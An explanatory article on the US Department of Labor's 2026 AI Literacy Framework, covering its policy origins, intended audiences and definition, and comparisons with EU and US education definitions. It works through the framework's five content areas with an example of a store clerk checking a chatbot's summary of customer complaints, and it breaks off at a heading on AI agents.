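# The US Department of Labor's AI Literacy Framework

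## What the Department of Labor issued, and to whom

The AI Literacy Framework is voluntary guidance from the US Department of Labor on what workers should know about using artificial intelligence (AI) and how to teach it to them. The Department published it on February 13, 2026. The Department uses "AI literacy" to mean the basic competencies that people need to use and evaluate AI responsibly. The framework focuses mainly on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code in response to instructions. It lists five content areas that training should cover and seven delivery principles for designing and teaching it.

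The Department of Labor (2026) released the framework as an attachment to the three-page Training and Employment Notice (TEN) 07-25. The framework is eleven pages long, and a second attachment summarizes it in a one-page graphic. Henry Mack, an assistant secretary, and Taylor Stockton, the Department's chief innovation officer, signed the notice.

Some accounts date the framework to March 2026 because much of the coverage came out then. Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Labor Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026) presented it as new on March 5. HR Law Watch, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, covered it on March 9 without giving an issue date. That month, the Department also launched a text-message course based on the framework.

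### The public workforce system

The notice was meant for the public workforce system, the chain of state and local bodies through which most federal job training money passes. At the top is the Employment and Training Administration (ETA), the part of the Department that funds and guides public job training. Most of the money reaches states and local areas under the system's main law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. The Act's core programs serve young people, adults, and "dislocated workers", broadly those who have lost their jobs through layoffs or closures.

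State and local workforce boards decide how to use WIOA money in their areas. People mostly use the system through American Job Centers, where job seekers can get career advice, help with a job search or a referral to training. Community colleges and other providers do much of the teaching. Registered Apprenticeship, which runs alongside this system, combines paid on-the-job training with instruction in programs that the Department or a state agency has approved.

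A laid-off warehouse worker who walks into a job center will therefore deal with the center's staff, and perhaps with a local college, but almost certainly not with ETA. ETA has to influence what that worker learns through those organizations, partly by sending them written advisories. States often pass these on. When ETA issued an earlier letter on AI skills in August 2025, Arizona's workforce agency, the Department of Economic Security, wrote a bulletin about it for local boards, service providers and its own staff, titled *Guidance for State and Local Workforce Development Systems on TEGL 03-25*.

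ETA addressed that August letter to six groups, all within the workforce system proper. It sent the February notice to thirteen. The additions include community and tribal colleges, state apprenticeship agencies, Job Corps centers (which train young people) and the officials who run state education departments. The framework has advice for employers and individual workers, but ETA did not address the notice to either group.

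### What a notice can and cannot require

ETA issues several kinds of advisory for different purposes. It uses Training and Employment Guidance Letters (TEGLs) to give state and local workforce systems policy and operational guidance, and TENs to announce meetings and publications or share general information. ETA numbers both by program year, which starts on July 1, so the number of a notice from February 2026 ends in "25".

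In TEN 07-25, under the heading "Action Requested", the Department of Labor only encourages the workforce and education systems to expand AI training and to use the framework as a resource for program design. The notice offers no funds, sets no deadline, requests no reports and changes no program rules. A guidance letter, by contrast, can include funding and procedures. For example, TEGL 02-25, *Industry-Driven Skills Training Fund Grant Program Application Instructions and Program Description* (2025), announced about $30 million in grants and explained how states could apply.

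The framework is voluntary guidance. A workforce board can ignore it without breaking any rule, employers don't have to train anyone, and workers don't have to take a course. Axios' *Labor Department unveils AI literacy framework*, the first report of the framework, reported that it imposes no new requirements on companies or workers and described the approach as light-touch.

Some readers have described the framework in firmer terms than the Department uses. Parker Poe's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues AI Literacy Framework*, a law firm's note to employers, treats it as a sign of how regulators expect organizations to handle AI adoption, training and governance. That seems to go further than the text, which says programs should keep the flexibility to define their own approach. NAWDP's *What is TEN 07-25?*, a summary from a professional association for workforce staff, says workforce systems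 "should begin integrating" AI literacy into existing services, which is slightly stronger than the Department's "encourages".

Still, the Department awards grants, so boards and colleges that hope for federal money have a reason to adopt its vocabulary. A later grant announcement or state policy could also turn what the Department now encourages into a requirement.

The framework does not bind its recipients, and the Department has not committed to keeping it, so a future administration could easily withdraw it. With TEN 06-25, the notice numbered just before this one, ETA canceled several older advisories that it judged outdated or inconsistent with the current administration's policies. According to NAWDP, they included a January 2023 letter on giving employers and job seekers better access to good jobs.

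### From executive order to framework

The framework followed about ten months of orders and plans. The first was Executive Order 14277, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, and which appears in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025). The order was mostly about schools and students, and it set up a White House task force on AI education. It also directed the secretary of labor to promote registered apprenticeships in the AI industry, according to JD Supra's *President Trump Issues Executive Order to Support AI Education and Workforce Development*. The Department of Labor described its own part more broadly, as protecting and preparing the American workforce for the challenges of the future.

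In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which extended the concern from young people to workers in general. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, traces the plan's workforce section to Order 14277 and to a companion order, 14278, on the skilled trades. The plan asked more of the Department than the order had:

- The Department was to work with other agencies to make AI skills a core objective of federal education and workforce funding, including apprenticeships and career and technical education, as the Department of Labor set out in its response to the plan.
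- It was to create an AI Workforce Research Hub to study the effect of AI on jobs and workers.
- It was to use discretionary money for the rapid retraining of people who lose jobs to AI. Goodwill's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan*, a summary from the job-training charity, lists this task and the research hub together.

In the same month, the Department of Education proposed to favor AI education in its discretionary grants and wrote to grantees about using federal funds for AI in teaching.

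In August 2025, the Departments of Labor, Commerce and Education jointly issued *America's Talent Strategy* in response to Order 14278. It made spreading AI literacy across the workforce and education systems a priority. The Department of Labor (2025) said that states and localities could pursue this under existing laws such as WIOA.

ETA responded to the April order on August 26 with TEGL 03-25, *Encouraging the Use of Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Funding* (Department of Labor, 2025). In this letter, which Arizona passed on, ETA asked state and local boards to use their WIOA programs for youth, adults and dislocated workers to build AI skills, and explained which parts of the law allow this.

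The letter also contained a first sketch of the framework, in three short paragraphs. It listed all five content areas in nearly their final wording: understand how AI works, explore its uses, prompt it effectively, evaluate what it produces and manage it responsibly. (A prompt is the instruction and background information that a user gives an AI system.) It also included five of the seven delivery principles, at least in outline. By February, the Department had added the other two, on preparing the managers, trainers and counselors who support learners and on keeping courses up to date, as well as a set of examples under every heading. The framework is best understood as an expansion of the August letter, which is how the Department presents it in the notice.

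### The four audiences

The Department wrote a separate passage for each of four groups: workers, employers, education and training providers, and state and local agencies. Each passage explains why the group might care about AI literacy and suggests where to start.

Workers (the Department of Labor includes job seekers and students) can start by trying an AI tool on a routine task, such as drafting emails, summarizing reports or organizing data. They can compare the result with how they would normally do the task, noticing where the tool saves time and where human judgment matters most. After that, they can explore tools specific to their industry, read job postings to see what employers say about AI, and look for further training.

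This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but the passage for workers doesn't warn them that trying it with a real customer file could break their employer's rules on confidential data. That warning comes several pages later, in the content area on responsible use.

The Department suggests that employers first review the workflows where AI tools are already appearing, such as writing reports, analyzing data or responding to customers, and ask where basic AI literacy would help. Employers can then decide how much each role needs to know, set up simple practice on common tasks and give staff clear internal guidance on appropriate use. The Department also suggests identifying roles that may need "deeper proficiency". HR Law Watch interprets this as deeper *non-AI* proficiency, but that is probably a mistake, because the surrounding sentences are about levels of AI skill.

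Education and training providers can start by reviewing their curricula for places to add AI literacy, either as a separate module or within existing courses. They can then have learners use AI tools on tasks from their own field, ideally with advice from local employers on which tools matter in the region. The Department acknowledges that many providers are unsure what to teach, how to assess competency and how to keep up with the technology. The framework gives a fairly full account of what to teach, but it helps much less with assessment because it includes no test or passing standard.

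ETA can reach state and local agencies more directly than the framework's other readers. These agencies can start by finding out how workers and employers in their region are adopting AI, then look for ways to fit AI literacy into the workshops, orientations and career services they already run. A job center might, for instance, add a half-hour on AI tools to its résumé workshop. The Department also wants agencies to make sure their own staff can discuss AI tools with the people they serve, which may be the harder task in a small office.

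None of the four passages goes into much detail. A hospital and a trucking company would get the same advice for employers, and the Department leaves each to work out what it means for its staff.

### Updates since February 2026

The Department called the February text an initial version and promised to update it regularly as AI advances, the labor market changes and users give feedback. It also asked for input on how to add industry-specific guidance, which it hoped would make the framework easier to use in apprenticeships, career and technical education, and training for current workers.

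ETA amends an advisory by issuing a "Change" to the original document. No Change or other revised version of TEN 07-25 had been found by early December 2026. At the end of May, the Department of Labor still listed the notice as active, with no rescissions or cancellations.

Industry-specific guidance had not appeared as part of the framework either. The closest thing is the AI in Registered Apprenticeship Innovation Portal, a website the Department of Labor launched during National Apprenticeship Week. The portal builds on the framework's objectives and includes training for particular industries. It is for organizations that run or want to start apprenticeships, so an employer without an apprenticeship program would find it less useful.

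The Department has not revised the framework in ten months, which would be unremarkable for most federal guidance but looks slow by the standard it set for training programs. In the seventh delivery principle, the Department notes that new AI capabilities and uses emerge every few months and advises programs to plan regular updates. It gave no date for updating the framework itself.

### Who has led the Department

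Lori Chavez-DeRemer was secretary of labor when the framework came out. She left in April 2026, and the White House announced that she was moving to a private-sector job. By then she had faced several accusations of misusing her office, Freking (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Senate approves Trump's pick to lead the Labor Department*.

Keith Sonderling, her deputy, became acting secretary. At the end of June, President Trump said he planned to nominate him for the permanent post (Tornone, *Trump taps acting Secretary Sonderling to lead DOL*, 2026). The Senate confirmed him on September 30 by 47 votes to 41 (CBS News, *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary*, 2026), and he took a ceremonial oath that October (Occupational Health & Safety, *Keith Sonderling Takes Ceremonial Oath as 31st US Labor Secretary*, 2026). Freking described Democratic objections to the administration's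 labor policies and to the Department's management of some Department of Education grant programs, but did not mention any objections to AI training.

While still deputy secretary, Sonderling told an audience in Washington that many workers hesitate to use AI because they lack "baseline AI literacy", and that the Department's planned AI Workforce Hub would include the framework among its resources. GovCIO's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* quotes him describing the hub as a central source of information for employers and workers. The federal web page *AI Workforce Hub* describes it instead as a research and development lab that will combine public and private data to study how AI is changing work.

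## How the framework defines AI literacy

The Department of Labor defines AI literacy as a "foundational set of competencies" that people need to use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly, with a primary focus on generative AI. The Department explains this one-sentence definition in about a page and adds detail through the five content areas. Several terms in the definition are narrower than they first appear.

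"Foundational" means the knowledge and skill that the Department thinks every worker and student should have. It doesn't include coding or technical mastery. Workers need some vocabulary and a rough idea of how the tools work, enough to know, for example, that the same request can produce different answers. The Department places managing and building AI systems above this level. A bookkeeper needs AI literacy to draft payment reminders with a chatbot, but would need more advanced skills to connect the chatbot to the company's accounts.

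The definition covers two abilities, using AI and evaluating it. Using AI includes giving clear instructions and recognizing which tasks AI suits. The meaning of evaluation is less clear. The definition refers to evaluating AI "technologies", which could include judging whether a tool is safe, fair or worth buying, but the matching content area is about checking whether a particular output is accurate, complete and right for the task. A worker with this skill could catch an invented figure in a report but might not recognize that the company had chosen a poor tool.

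The framework's first content area covers how AI works, but its definition of AI literacy doesn't include that knowledge. The Department treats it mainly as a way to help people apply, prompt and evaluate AI tools better.

"Responsibly" describes the worker's own conduct. Responsible workers keep confidential data out of AI tools, follow their employer's policies, avoid plagiarism and impersonation, take more care when the stakes are high, and are accountable for the results. The Department advises employers to give staff clear guidance, but its account of responsible use doesn't cover how employers use AI to manage people. This omission is part of the objection that workers' rights are missing.

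### The focus on generative AI

The Department says it concentrates on generative AI because generative tools are the most transformative and widespread applications of AI, and because many people mean generative AI when they say "AI". It acknowledges that AI also includes older rule-based systems, machine learning models and computer vision.

The Department offers no figures for the first claim. The second is probably true of everyday speech, but it is a weak basis for a training program, since people may most need to learn about systems they don't already think of as AI. The Department doesn't make the better practical argument, which is that a job center can teach someone to use a chatbot in an afternoon with free tools but has no access to the software local employers use for hiring.

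The framework's focus gives little attention to the AI that employers can use to screen applicants, set shifts or monitor productivity. Many of these systems predict or rank instead of producing text, and the people they affect usually don't prompt them. A laid-off warehouse worker might first encounter AI as a program that ranks job applications. Lessons in writing prompts and checking answers would be little help, because the worker can't instruct that program and may never see its output.

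The Department mentions scheduling as a task that workers can do with AI, and it lists systems that generate recommendations, risk assessments or forecasts as aids to workers' own decisions. Neither example covers people whose shifts or job prospects depend on such a system.

The word "primary" leaves room for an instructor to spend an hour on hiring software and still follow the framework. The Department also suggests preparing career counselors to explain how AI affects job searches, which could easily include applicant screening. Employers can use generative models to rank résumés too, so the boundary isn't purely technical. Still, the framework is mostly about AI that workers operate themselves, with much less on AI that others use on them.

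The Department of Labor could have started from a broader definition of AI. Executive Order 14277, the order behind the framework, takes its definition from federal law. *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), a U.S. Department of Education notice about grants for AI education, quotes that definition, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. The definition fits applicant screening systems at least as well as it fits chatbots.

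### Literacy, proficiency and fluency

Employers and course providers often use "AI proficiency" and "AI fluency" alongside "AI literacy". The Department of Labor notes that some people use these terms for higher levels of mastery, while others use them as synonyms. In the framework, "proficiency" generally means the next step up from literacy, including more direct management of complex AI systems, and "fluency" has no separate meaning.

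The framework has no scale of levels either. The Department says that stating a job needs AI literacy isn't enough in most workplaces, and that employers and others may need to define the specific skills and depth of knowledge for each role. The main reason is that jobs differ so much. A paralegal and a machine operator may both have to check an AI tool's output, but they would check it against different sources, and mistakes would have different consequences. The Department also wants programs to remain free to choose their own approach.

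This is reasonable, but if each employer and college sets its own standard, a hiring manager won't learn much from seeing "AI literate" on a résumé. A shop with eight employees also probably won't write a skills profile for every role, as a large company can.

A common scale is possible. OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), a framework for schools, has three levels for each competence. For checking AI outputs, they run as follows:

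- **Basic:** learners understand why they should verify AI output and know how to do so.
- **Intermediate:** they verify it for accuracy and relevance, using trusted sources and the demands of the task.
- **Advanced:** they decide whether to accept, revise or reject it, and can justify the decision.

None of this is specific to school subjects, so the Department of Labor could adapt it for work without writing separate standards for every occupation. Employers would still have to decide which level each job needed.

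The U.S. Department of Education also avoided finer distinctions. It declined public requests to define terms such as "AI fluency", "generative AI" and "prompting", partly because it thought extra definitions would limit how it could use its grant priority.

### What changed from the August 2025 draft

TEGL 03-25, the Department of Labor's August letter, listed the components of AI literacy but didn't define the term. The February 2026 framework added a definition and a stated focus on generative AI. The letter had mentioned generative AI only in a separate passage about the Department's general list of basic computer skills.

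The Department renamed three of the content areas. "Understanding the basics about how AI works" became "Understand AI Principles", only a change of style. "Prompting AI effectively" became "Direct AI Effectively". The new verb is a little broader, and the February text covers supplying data and examples and refining results over several rounds, as well as wording the request. "Managing AI responsibly" became "Use AI Responsibly". The Department didn't explain this last change, but it fits the decision to treat managing AI systems as a more advanced skill.

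In August, the Department said that responsible AI methods should include appropriate cybersecurity practices. This is one of the items missing from the February text, which still covers secure use and the protection of sensitive information but never mentions cybersecurity. These topics only partly overlap. Keeping client records out of a chatbot protects confidentiality, but cybersecurity would also include recognizing a fake AI app or a convincing phishing email written with AI.

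The August letter also listed four complementary skills and prerequisites: digital literacy, digital resilience, information literacy and broadband access. The February version kept digital literacy and broadband, added access to devices, and dropped the other two. Information literacy, the ability to find and judge information, is partly covered by the framework's guidance to check AI output against trusted sources. Digital resilience, or adapting as technology changes, has no obvious equivalent among the content areas. The Department now relies more on courses to keep up with those changes and wants providers to update them regularly.

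The five content areas also omit a computer skill listed in the August letter: assessing the source of other people's content when AI might have generated or altered it. An insurance clerk who receives a doctored photograph with a claim would need this skill, but the content areas deal with output that workers request themselves. The February notice does direct readers to the wider collection of skills lists, so a diligent course designer could still find it there.

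These may well have been editing decisions rather than policy changes. The one-page graphic published with the framework still uses much of the August wording, such as AI's "core concepts, capabilities and limitations".

### Comparison with four other definitions

AI literacy has no standard definition. The European Commission, in *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, named the lack of a shared definition as one of the main obstacles to teaching it. Four definitions are useful for comparison with the Department of Labor's: one that the researchers Duri Long and Brian Magerko proposed in 2020, one in the European Union's AI Act, one in the schools framework from the Commission and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and one that the US Department of Education uses for grants.

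| Source | Who is covered | Which AI | Understanding AI that others use on a person | Is anyone obliged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Labor | Workers and students | Mainly generative AI | Not in the definition | No |
| Long and Magerko | People in general | AI in general | Partly, through critical evaluation | No |
| EU AI Act | Organizations that develop or use AI, and people affected by it | AI in general, including predictive systems | Yes | Yes, organizations that develop or use AI |
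| OECD / European Union | Primary and secondary pupils | AI in general, including predictive systems | Yes | No |
| U.S. Department of Education | Learners | AI as defined in federal law, including predictive systems | Implied | No, though it can be a condition of a grant |

Long and Magerko's paper, *What is AI Literacy? Competencies and Design Considerations*, is the historical starting point for much of this work. It defines AI literacy as competencies that let people critically evaluate AI, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They wrote it more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so they had no reason to single out generative AI. The Department of Labor's definition is similar enough that the department may have borrowed from theirs, directly or indirectly, but it cites no source. Its definition omits the word "critically" and doesn't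 mention life outside work.

### The EU's AI Act and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act uses "provider" for an organization that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for one that uses a system in its work, such as a company that sorts job applications with AI. Article 3 defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and "affected persons" to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the full wording in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

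The job applicants are affected persons, so the European definition includes them. The legal duty in Article 4 is narrower. Providers and deployers have to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate or use AI on their behalf, but they only have to consider the people they will use it on. The company would therefore have to support its recruiters' AI literacy, but it wouldn't have to train the applicants.

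The EU weakened this duty in 2026. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced the requirement with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. This change would have brought the EU close to the American approach.

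The final law kept a weaker version of the AI literacy duty. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organizations must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Parliament and the Council argued mainly that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of provider and deployer and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The Commission and national governments must now help organizations meet the duty, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The changes took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

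Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, another law firm's summary, describes the obligation as maintained but softened. That seems right, because a European employer that uses AI and does nothing about its staff's AI literacy is still breaking the law, but employers no longer have to aim for a "sufficient" level. American employers can ignore the Department of Labor's framework, which never set such a level. In Europe, an identical course for everyone might still fall short, because the measures have to take account of what staff already know and where they will use the AI.

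### The two education definitions

The OECD and the European Commission presented their AI literacy framework for schools in Brussels on June 18, 2026. The Commission describes AI literacy as the technical knowledge, durable skills and "future-ready attitudes" that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. Learners should be able to engage with AI, create with it, manage it and shape it, while critically evaluating its benefits, risks and ethical implications. The framework has 19 competences, grouped under engaging, creating, managing and shaping.

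The schools framework includes managing AI among the skills for schoolchildren, while the Department of Labor's framework makes it an advanced skill for workers. This is partly because they use the term differently. In the schools framework, managing AI means deciding which parts of a task to give it and checking the results, much of which the Department of Labor would count as ordinary use.

The more important difference is how the schools framework treats AI that other people control. One competence in OECD / European Union covers predictive systems and how their recommendations can limit what people see. Another covers bias and suggests a lesson on why facial recognition works better for some groups than for others. At the advanced level, learners analyze how companies and institutions may use AI to serve particular interests, and how AI may shape people's behavior as workers. A 16-year-old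 who reached that level would have learned more about hiring software than an adult whose course covered only the Department of Labor's five content areas.

In July 2025, the US Department of Education's *Proposed Priority and Definitions* defined AI literacy in nearly the same words as the draft of the schools framework, which TeachAI's *Do Our Students Have the Knowledge and Skills that Matter* reproduces. The most noticeable difference was that "ethical implications" became "implications".

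More than 300 parties commented on the U.S. Department of Education's proposed priority, and some asked for more attention to ethics and to the social and political effects of AI. The department added civic awareness, ethical reasoning and "critical social inquiry" to the final version, which took effect on May 13, 2026. The priority also covers teaching students to detect disinformation made with AI.

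This definition doesn't oblige schools to do anything. *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* (Bailey, 2026) stresses that the priority is not a regulation, a mandate or a new program. However, the Department of Education can attach the priority to a grant competition and then give extra points to applications that meet it, or refuse to consider any that don't.

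The US Departments of Labor and Education therefore define AI literacy differently, even though the Department of Labor presents its framework as a complement to the Department of Education's guidance. A community college could end up using the broader definition in a grant application for its students and the narrower one in a course for job seekers.

A trade article in THE Journal, *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy*, credits the Department of Education with an AI literacy framework from June 2024, probably by mistake. The framework that best fits the description is *AI Literacy*, which Mills, Ruiz and colleagues (2024) wrote for Digital Promise, an education nonprofit. One commenter on the 2025 proposal suggested Digital Promise's definition word for word, but the Department of Education rejected the suggestion.

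## The five content areas, step by step

*The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* covers the five content areas in about three pages. Under each area, the Department lists five examples of what a course might teach, most of them one sentence long. A course can skip some of these examples and add others. The Department describes what AI tools do but rarely explains why, although knowing the reasons helps workers predict where a tool will go wrong.

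A made-up example shows how the five areas connect. A clerk at a furniture store has twelve customer complaints, and her manager wants a summary before deciding whether to change delivery companies. The clerk gives the complaints to a chatbot. According to its summary, nine are about late delivery. The clerk counts the late-delivery complaints herself and finds seven.

### Understand AI principles

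The first area covers what AI is and how it works. The Department first explains that AI systems generate answers from statistical patterns, so the same input can produce different outputs.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts text. The model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to follow the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If the answer so far reads "Most customers complained about late", the model might give "delivery" a probability of 80 percent and "deliveries" 12 percent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

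Most chatbots pick each token partly at random, in line with these probabilities, so about one run in eight would continue with "deliveries". Each choice becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so a small early difference can grow into a different answer. The clerk could submit the same complaints twice and get "nine" the first time and "eight" the second. Answers also change for other reasons, such as a model update or a web search that returns new pages.

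Another of the Department's examples is the difference between training and inference. Training is how a developer sets a language model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers it contains. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely. In later rounds, developers also reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can confirm as correct. Inference happens when the clerk presses Enter. The model calculates an answer from her prompt, and its parameters don't change.

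This means the clerk can't teach the model anything permanent by correcting it. If she points out that a late refund isn't a late delivery, the correction works because it is now in the conversation. In a new conversation she would have to repeat it, unless the tool saves notes from earlier chats and adds them to the prompt. The model also has no information about last week's deliveries unless she supplies it or the tool can look it up.

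The Department warns that AI can produce confident but incorrect answers, known as hallucinations, and tells workers to verify results. It doesn't explain what causes them. Part of the reason is that models are trained to predict likely text, and a false date can look as likely as the true one. The most likely answer is usually right when thousands of people have written about a fact, but when few have, the model still produces a plausible answer in the same confident tone. Developers can make this worse by scoring models only on correct answers, because a guess then has a better chance of earning credit than "I don't know". Workers therefore have more reason to doubt exact figures, quotations, references and obscure names than common knowledge.

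The clerk's "nine" is a slightly different kind of error. The model had all twelve complaints in its prompt, but a model can write a plausible total in a summary without first sorting the complaints one by one.

The other two examples are simpler. "Capabilities and modalities" covers what AI can do and in which formats, including text, sound and images. Some of the store's complaints might be voicemails or photographs of a broken table, and many tools can process those too. "Human design and oversight" means that people chose each system's data, goals and settings. If a developer rewards quick, complete answers, its chatbot may summarize the complaints immediately when it would have been better to ask what counts as late.

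### Explore AI uses

The second area is a tour of workplace uses, in five groups that overlap a good deal. All of them could come up at the furniture store:

- The clerk's summary is an example of a productivity tool, a group that also includes drafting documents and outlining presentations.
- Information support means answering questions and finding background material, for instance on what the store's refund policy says about late orders.
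- For creative assistance, she might ask for five versions of an apology and rewrite the best one.
- Task-specific applications include transcribing the voicemails and entering the complaints in a spreadsheet. The Department also mentions writing short pieces of code and organizing complicated schedules.
- Decision-support systems produce recommendations, risk assessments or forecasts. The manager might use one to estimate how many orders a different delivery company would get there on time.

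Information support depends on where the answer comes from, which the Department doesn't discuss. A chatbot can answer a question about refunds from patterns in its parameters, and will then describe a typical store's policy. Or the tool can first retrieve the store's own policy and add it to the prompt. The two answers may look the same, but the clerk can tell them apart by asking for the passage in the policy and opening the document to check for it.

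The Department hopes that exploring these uses will help workers recognize when to apply AI and where they still need human input, but it gives no rule for deciding. A reasonable one is to ask how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to notice. Five versions of an apology are a good use by that standard, since the clerk will read them all and can throw away the bad ones. A forecast about delivery companies is a worse use, because it could take months to find out that it was wrong.

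The summary is somewhere in between. Twelve complaints take perhaps fifteen minutes to read, so the chatbot saves little time if the clerk checks its summary properly. It would save far more with several hundred complaints, but then she couldn't count them all again.

### Direct AI effectively

The third area covers how to give instructions. The clerk's first attempt is short:

> Summarize these complaints.

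The chatbot returns a pleasant paragraph about customers frustrated with delivery, quality and communication. Nothing in it is clearly false, but the manager can't use it. The prompt leaves out who will read the summary, what decision depends on it and whether numbers matter, so the model produces something close to an average summary of complaints.

Her second attempt is better:

> These are twelve complaints our furniture store received in November. My manager will use the summary to decide whether to change delivery companies. Assign each complaint one main cause: late delivery, damaged item, wrong item or billing. Make a table with the complaint number, the cause and the sentence that shows it. Then give the total for each cause.

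This prompt covers three of the Department's five examples. The first two sentences provide "contextual framing", meaning the background, audience and goal. The rest uses "prompting techniques", in this case an order of steps and a specified format. The complaints she pastes underneath are the "relevant input data".

Context improves the result because the model calculates every token from the whole prompt and what it has already written. Once the prompt mentions a decision about delivery companies, the model is more likely to write about delivery times and causes, and less likely to make general remarks about customer satisfaction. Supplying the complaints lets the model use their actual text instead of what complaints usually contain. But too much context can make the result worse. If the clerk also pasted in three years of old emails, the model could confuse them with the complaints or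 miss a detail in the middle.

Asking the chatbot to label each complaint with a cause before it gives the totals helps in a similar way, because the model can then predict the totals from labels already in the text. This matters less for accuracy than it did a few years ago, since many recent models work through intermediate steps without being told to. It still lets the clerk see how the chatbot classified each complaint.

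The Department also advises workers to avoid vague or misleading prompts. "Summarize these complaints" is vague, and "Explain how late deliveries are causing our complaints" is misleading because it assumes the answer. A model's answer often builds on the assumption in the question, so the manager would receive a persuasive case for changing delivery companies regardless of what the customers had written.

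The remaining example is iterating on outputs, which means using follow-up prompts to refine a result. To do this, the clerk first has to find out what is wrong with the result.

### Evaluate AI outputs

The better prompt produces a neat table and a total of nine late deliveries. The clerk now reads all twelve complaints and counts the late deliveries herself.

| Main cause | Chatbot's total | Clerk's recount |
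|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 9 | 7 |
| Damaged item | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong item | 1 | 1 |
| Billing | 1 | 2 |

The chatbot misfiled two complaints as late deliveries. One customer had waited six weeks for a refund, not a delivery. Another wrote that the delivery crew "finally" brought a cabinet with a broken glass door, but it came on the day the store had promised. Both columns add up to twelve, so the clerk couldn't have found the errors by checking the arithmetic and had to go back to the complaints.

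The Department calls this verifying factual accuracy, which means comparing the output with trusted sources or known information. Here the clerk already has the source, but when the chatbot gives an outside fact, such as a legal deadline for refunds, the clerk needs a source that doesn't depend on the chatbot. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure isn't enough, because the reply comes from the same model and may be wrong in the same way.

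She could fix two rows by hand, which would be quickest. If she expects to do this every month, a follow-up prompt is worth the trouble:

> Count a complaint as late delivery only if the order arrived after the promised date or has not arrived. Count a complaint about a late refund as billing. Redo the table.

The new total is seven. She still checks the new table against her own count, since a chatbot can correct two rows and also change another row that was already right.

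The Department's other examples include checking that an output is complete and clear. The table isn't complete. The customer with the broken glass door also wrote that her son had cut his hand on it. The chatbot correctly filed her complaint as a damaged item, but a manager who saw only the totals would never learn about the injury.

Workers should also look for gaps and logical errors. Suppose the chatbot also recommends replacing the delivery company because late delivery is the most common complaint. That doesn't follow, because some of the seven orders may have left the store's warehouse late. The same gap affects "strategic intent", the Department's term for whether the output does the job it is meant for. The manager wants to know whether the delivery company is at fault, so the clerk has to add the date each order left the warehouse.

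Human judgment comes last. The Department uses the term to mean a worker's own expertise and sense of the situation. The clerk might know that a snowstorm closed the main road for four days in November. Nobody mentioned it in the complaints, so the chatbot couldn't take it into account.

The two errors matter, but correcting them might not change the decision. Late delivery is the leading complaint whether the count is nine out of twelve (75 percent) or seven (58 percent). The injury would probably matter more to the store than the miscount. The Department is right to ask for more than fact-checking, but it gives no advice on how much checking is enough, and a clerk who did all of this for every email would save no time. People who know how to check may still not do it, and researchers have studied this in experiments.

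### Use AI responsibly

The complaints contain customers' names, addresses and order numbers. The clerk has to decide how to handle this information before she writes her first prompt, although the Department puts responsible use last. A course that follows the framework's order could have learners pasting real documents into a chatbot in the third lesson but not hearing about confidential data until the fifth.

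When she submits the complaints to an outside chatbot, they leave the store's systems. Her browser sends the text to computers that the chatbot's provider owns or rents, and the model processes it there. Encryption protects the text on the way, but an ordinary service has to decrypt it to produce an answer. What happens next depends on the contract and the settings:

- The provider may store the conversation, sometimes for a while after the user deletes it from the screen.
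- Its staff or contractors may read some conversations to investigate abuse or improve the product.
- It may use conversations to train later models. A model can occasionally reproduce parts of its training text, and removing one customer's details from a finished model is difficult.
- Hackers could steal stored conversations, and a court could order the provider to hand them over.

Business contracts often rule out training on customers' data and limit how long the provider keeps it. Free accounts usually offer weaker protection. The same chatbot can therefore be acceptable to use through the store's account but not through the clerk's own.

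The summary doesn't need names, so the clerk replaces them with the numbers 1 to 12 and deletes the addresses and order numbers. The clerk keeps the list that matches numbers to customers in the store's own files, so the manager can still find out who number 11 is and call her about her son's hand. Removing these details makes the complaints safer to share but not anonymous, since a customer who writes that she runs the bakery opposite the store is easy to identify. If the store bans customer data from outside tools altogether, removing the names may not be enough, and the clerk should ask before going ahead.

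The Department's second example is following workplace policies, including rules for particular tools. Its third is avoiding misuse, such as plagiarism, impersonation or other harm, and knowing how to report it. At the store, impersonation could be as ordinary as sending AI-written apologies under the name of a manager who has never seen them.

The fourth example, managing context-specific risks, means taking more care when the stakes are higher. A miscount in a summary for a staff meeting is a nuisance, but the same mistake could cost the store money if it sends the summary to its insurer after the injury.

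Finally, workers remain accountable for what they produce with AI. If the manager acts on the figure of nine, the clerk can't blame the chatbot. That seems fair here, because she had twelve complaints and enough time to read them.

### What changes with AI agents

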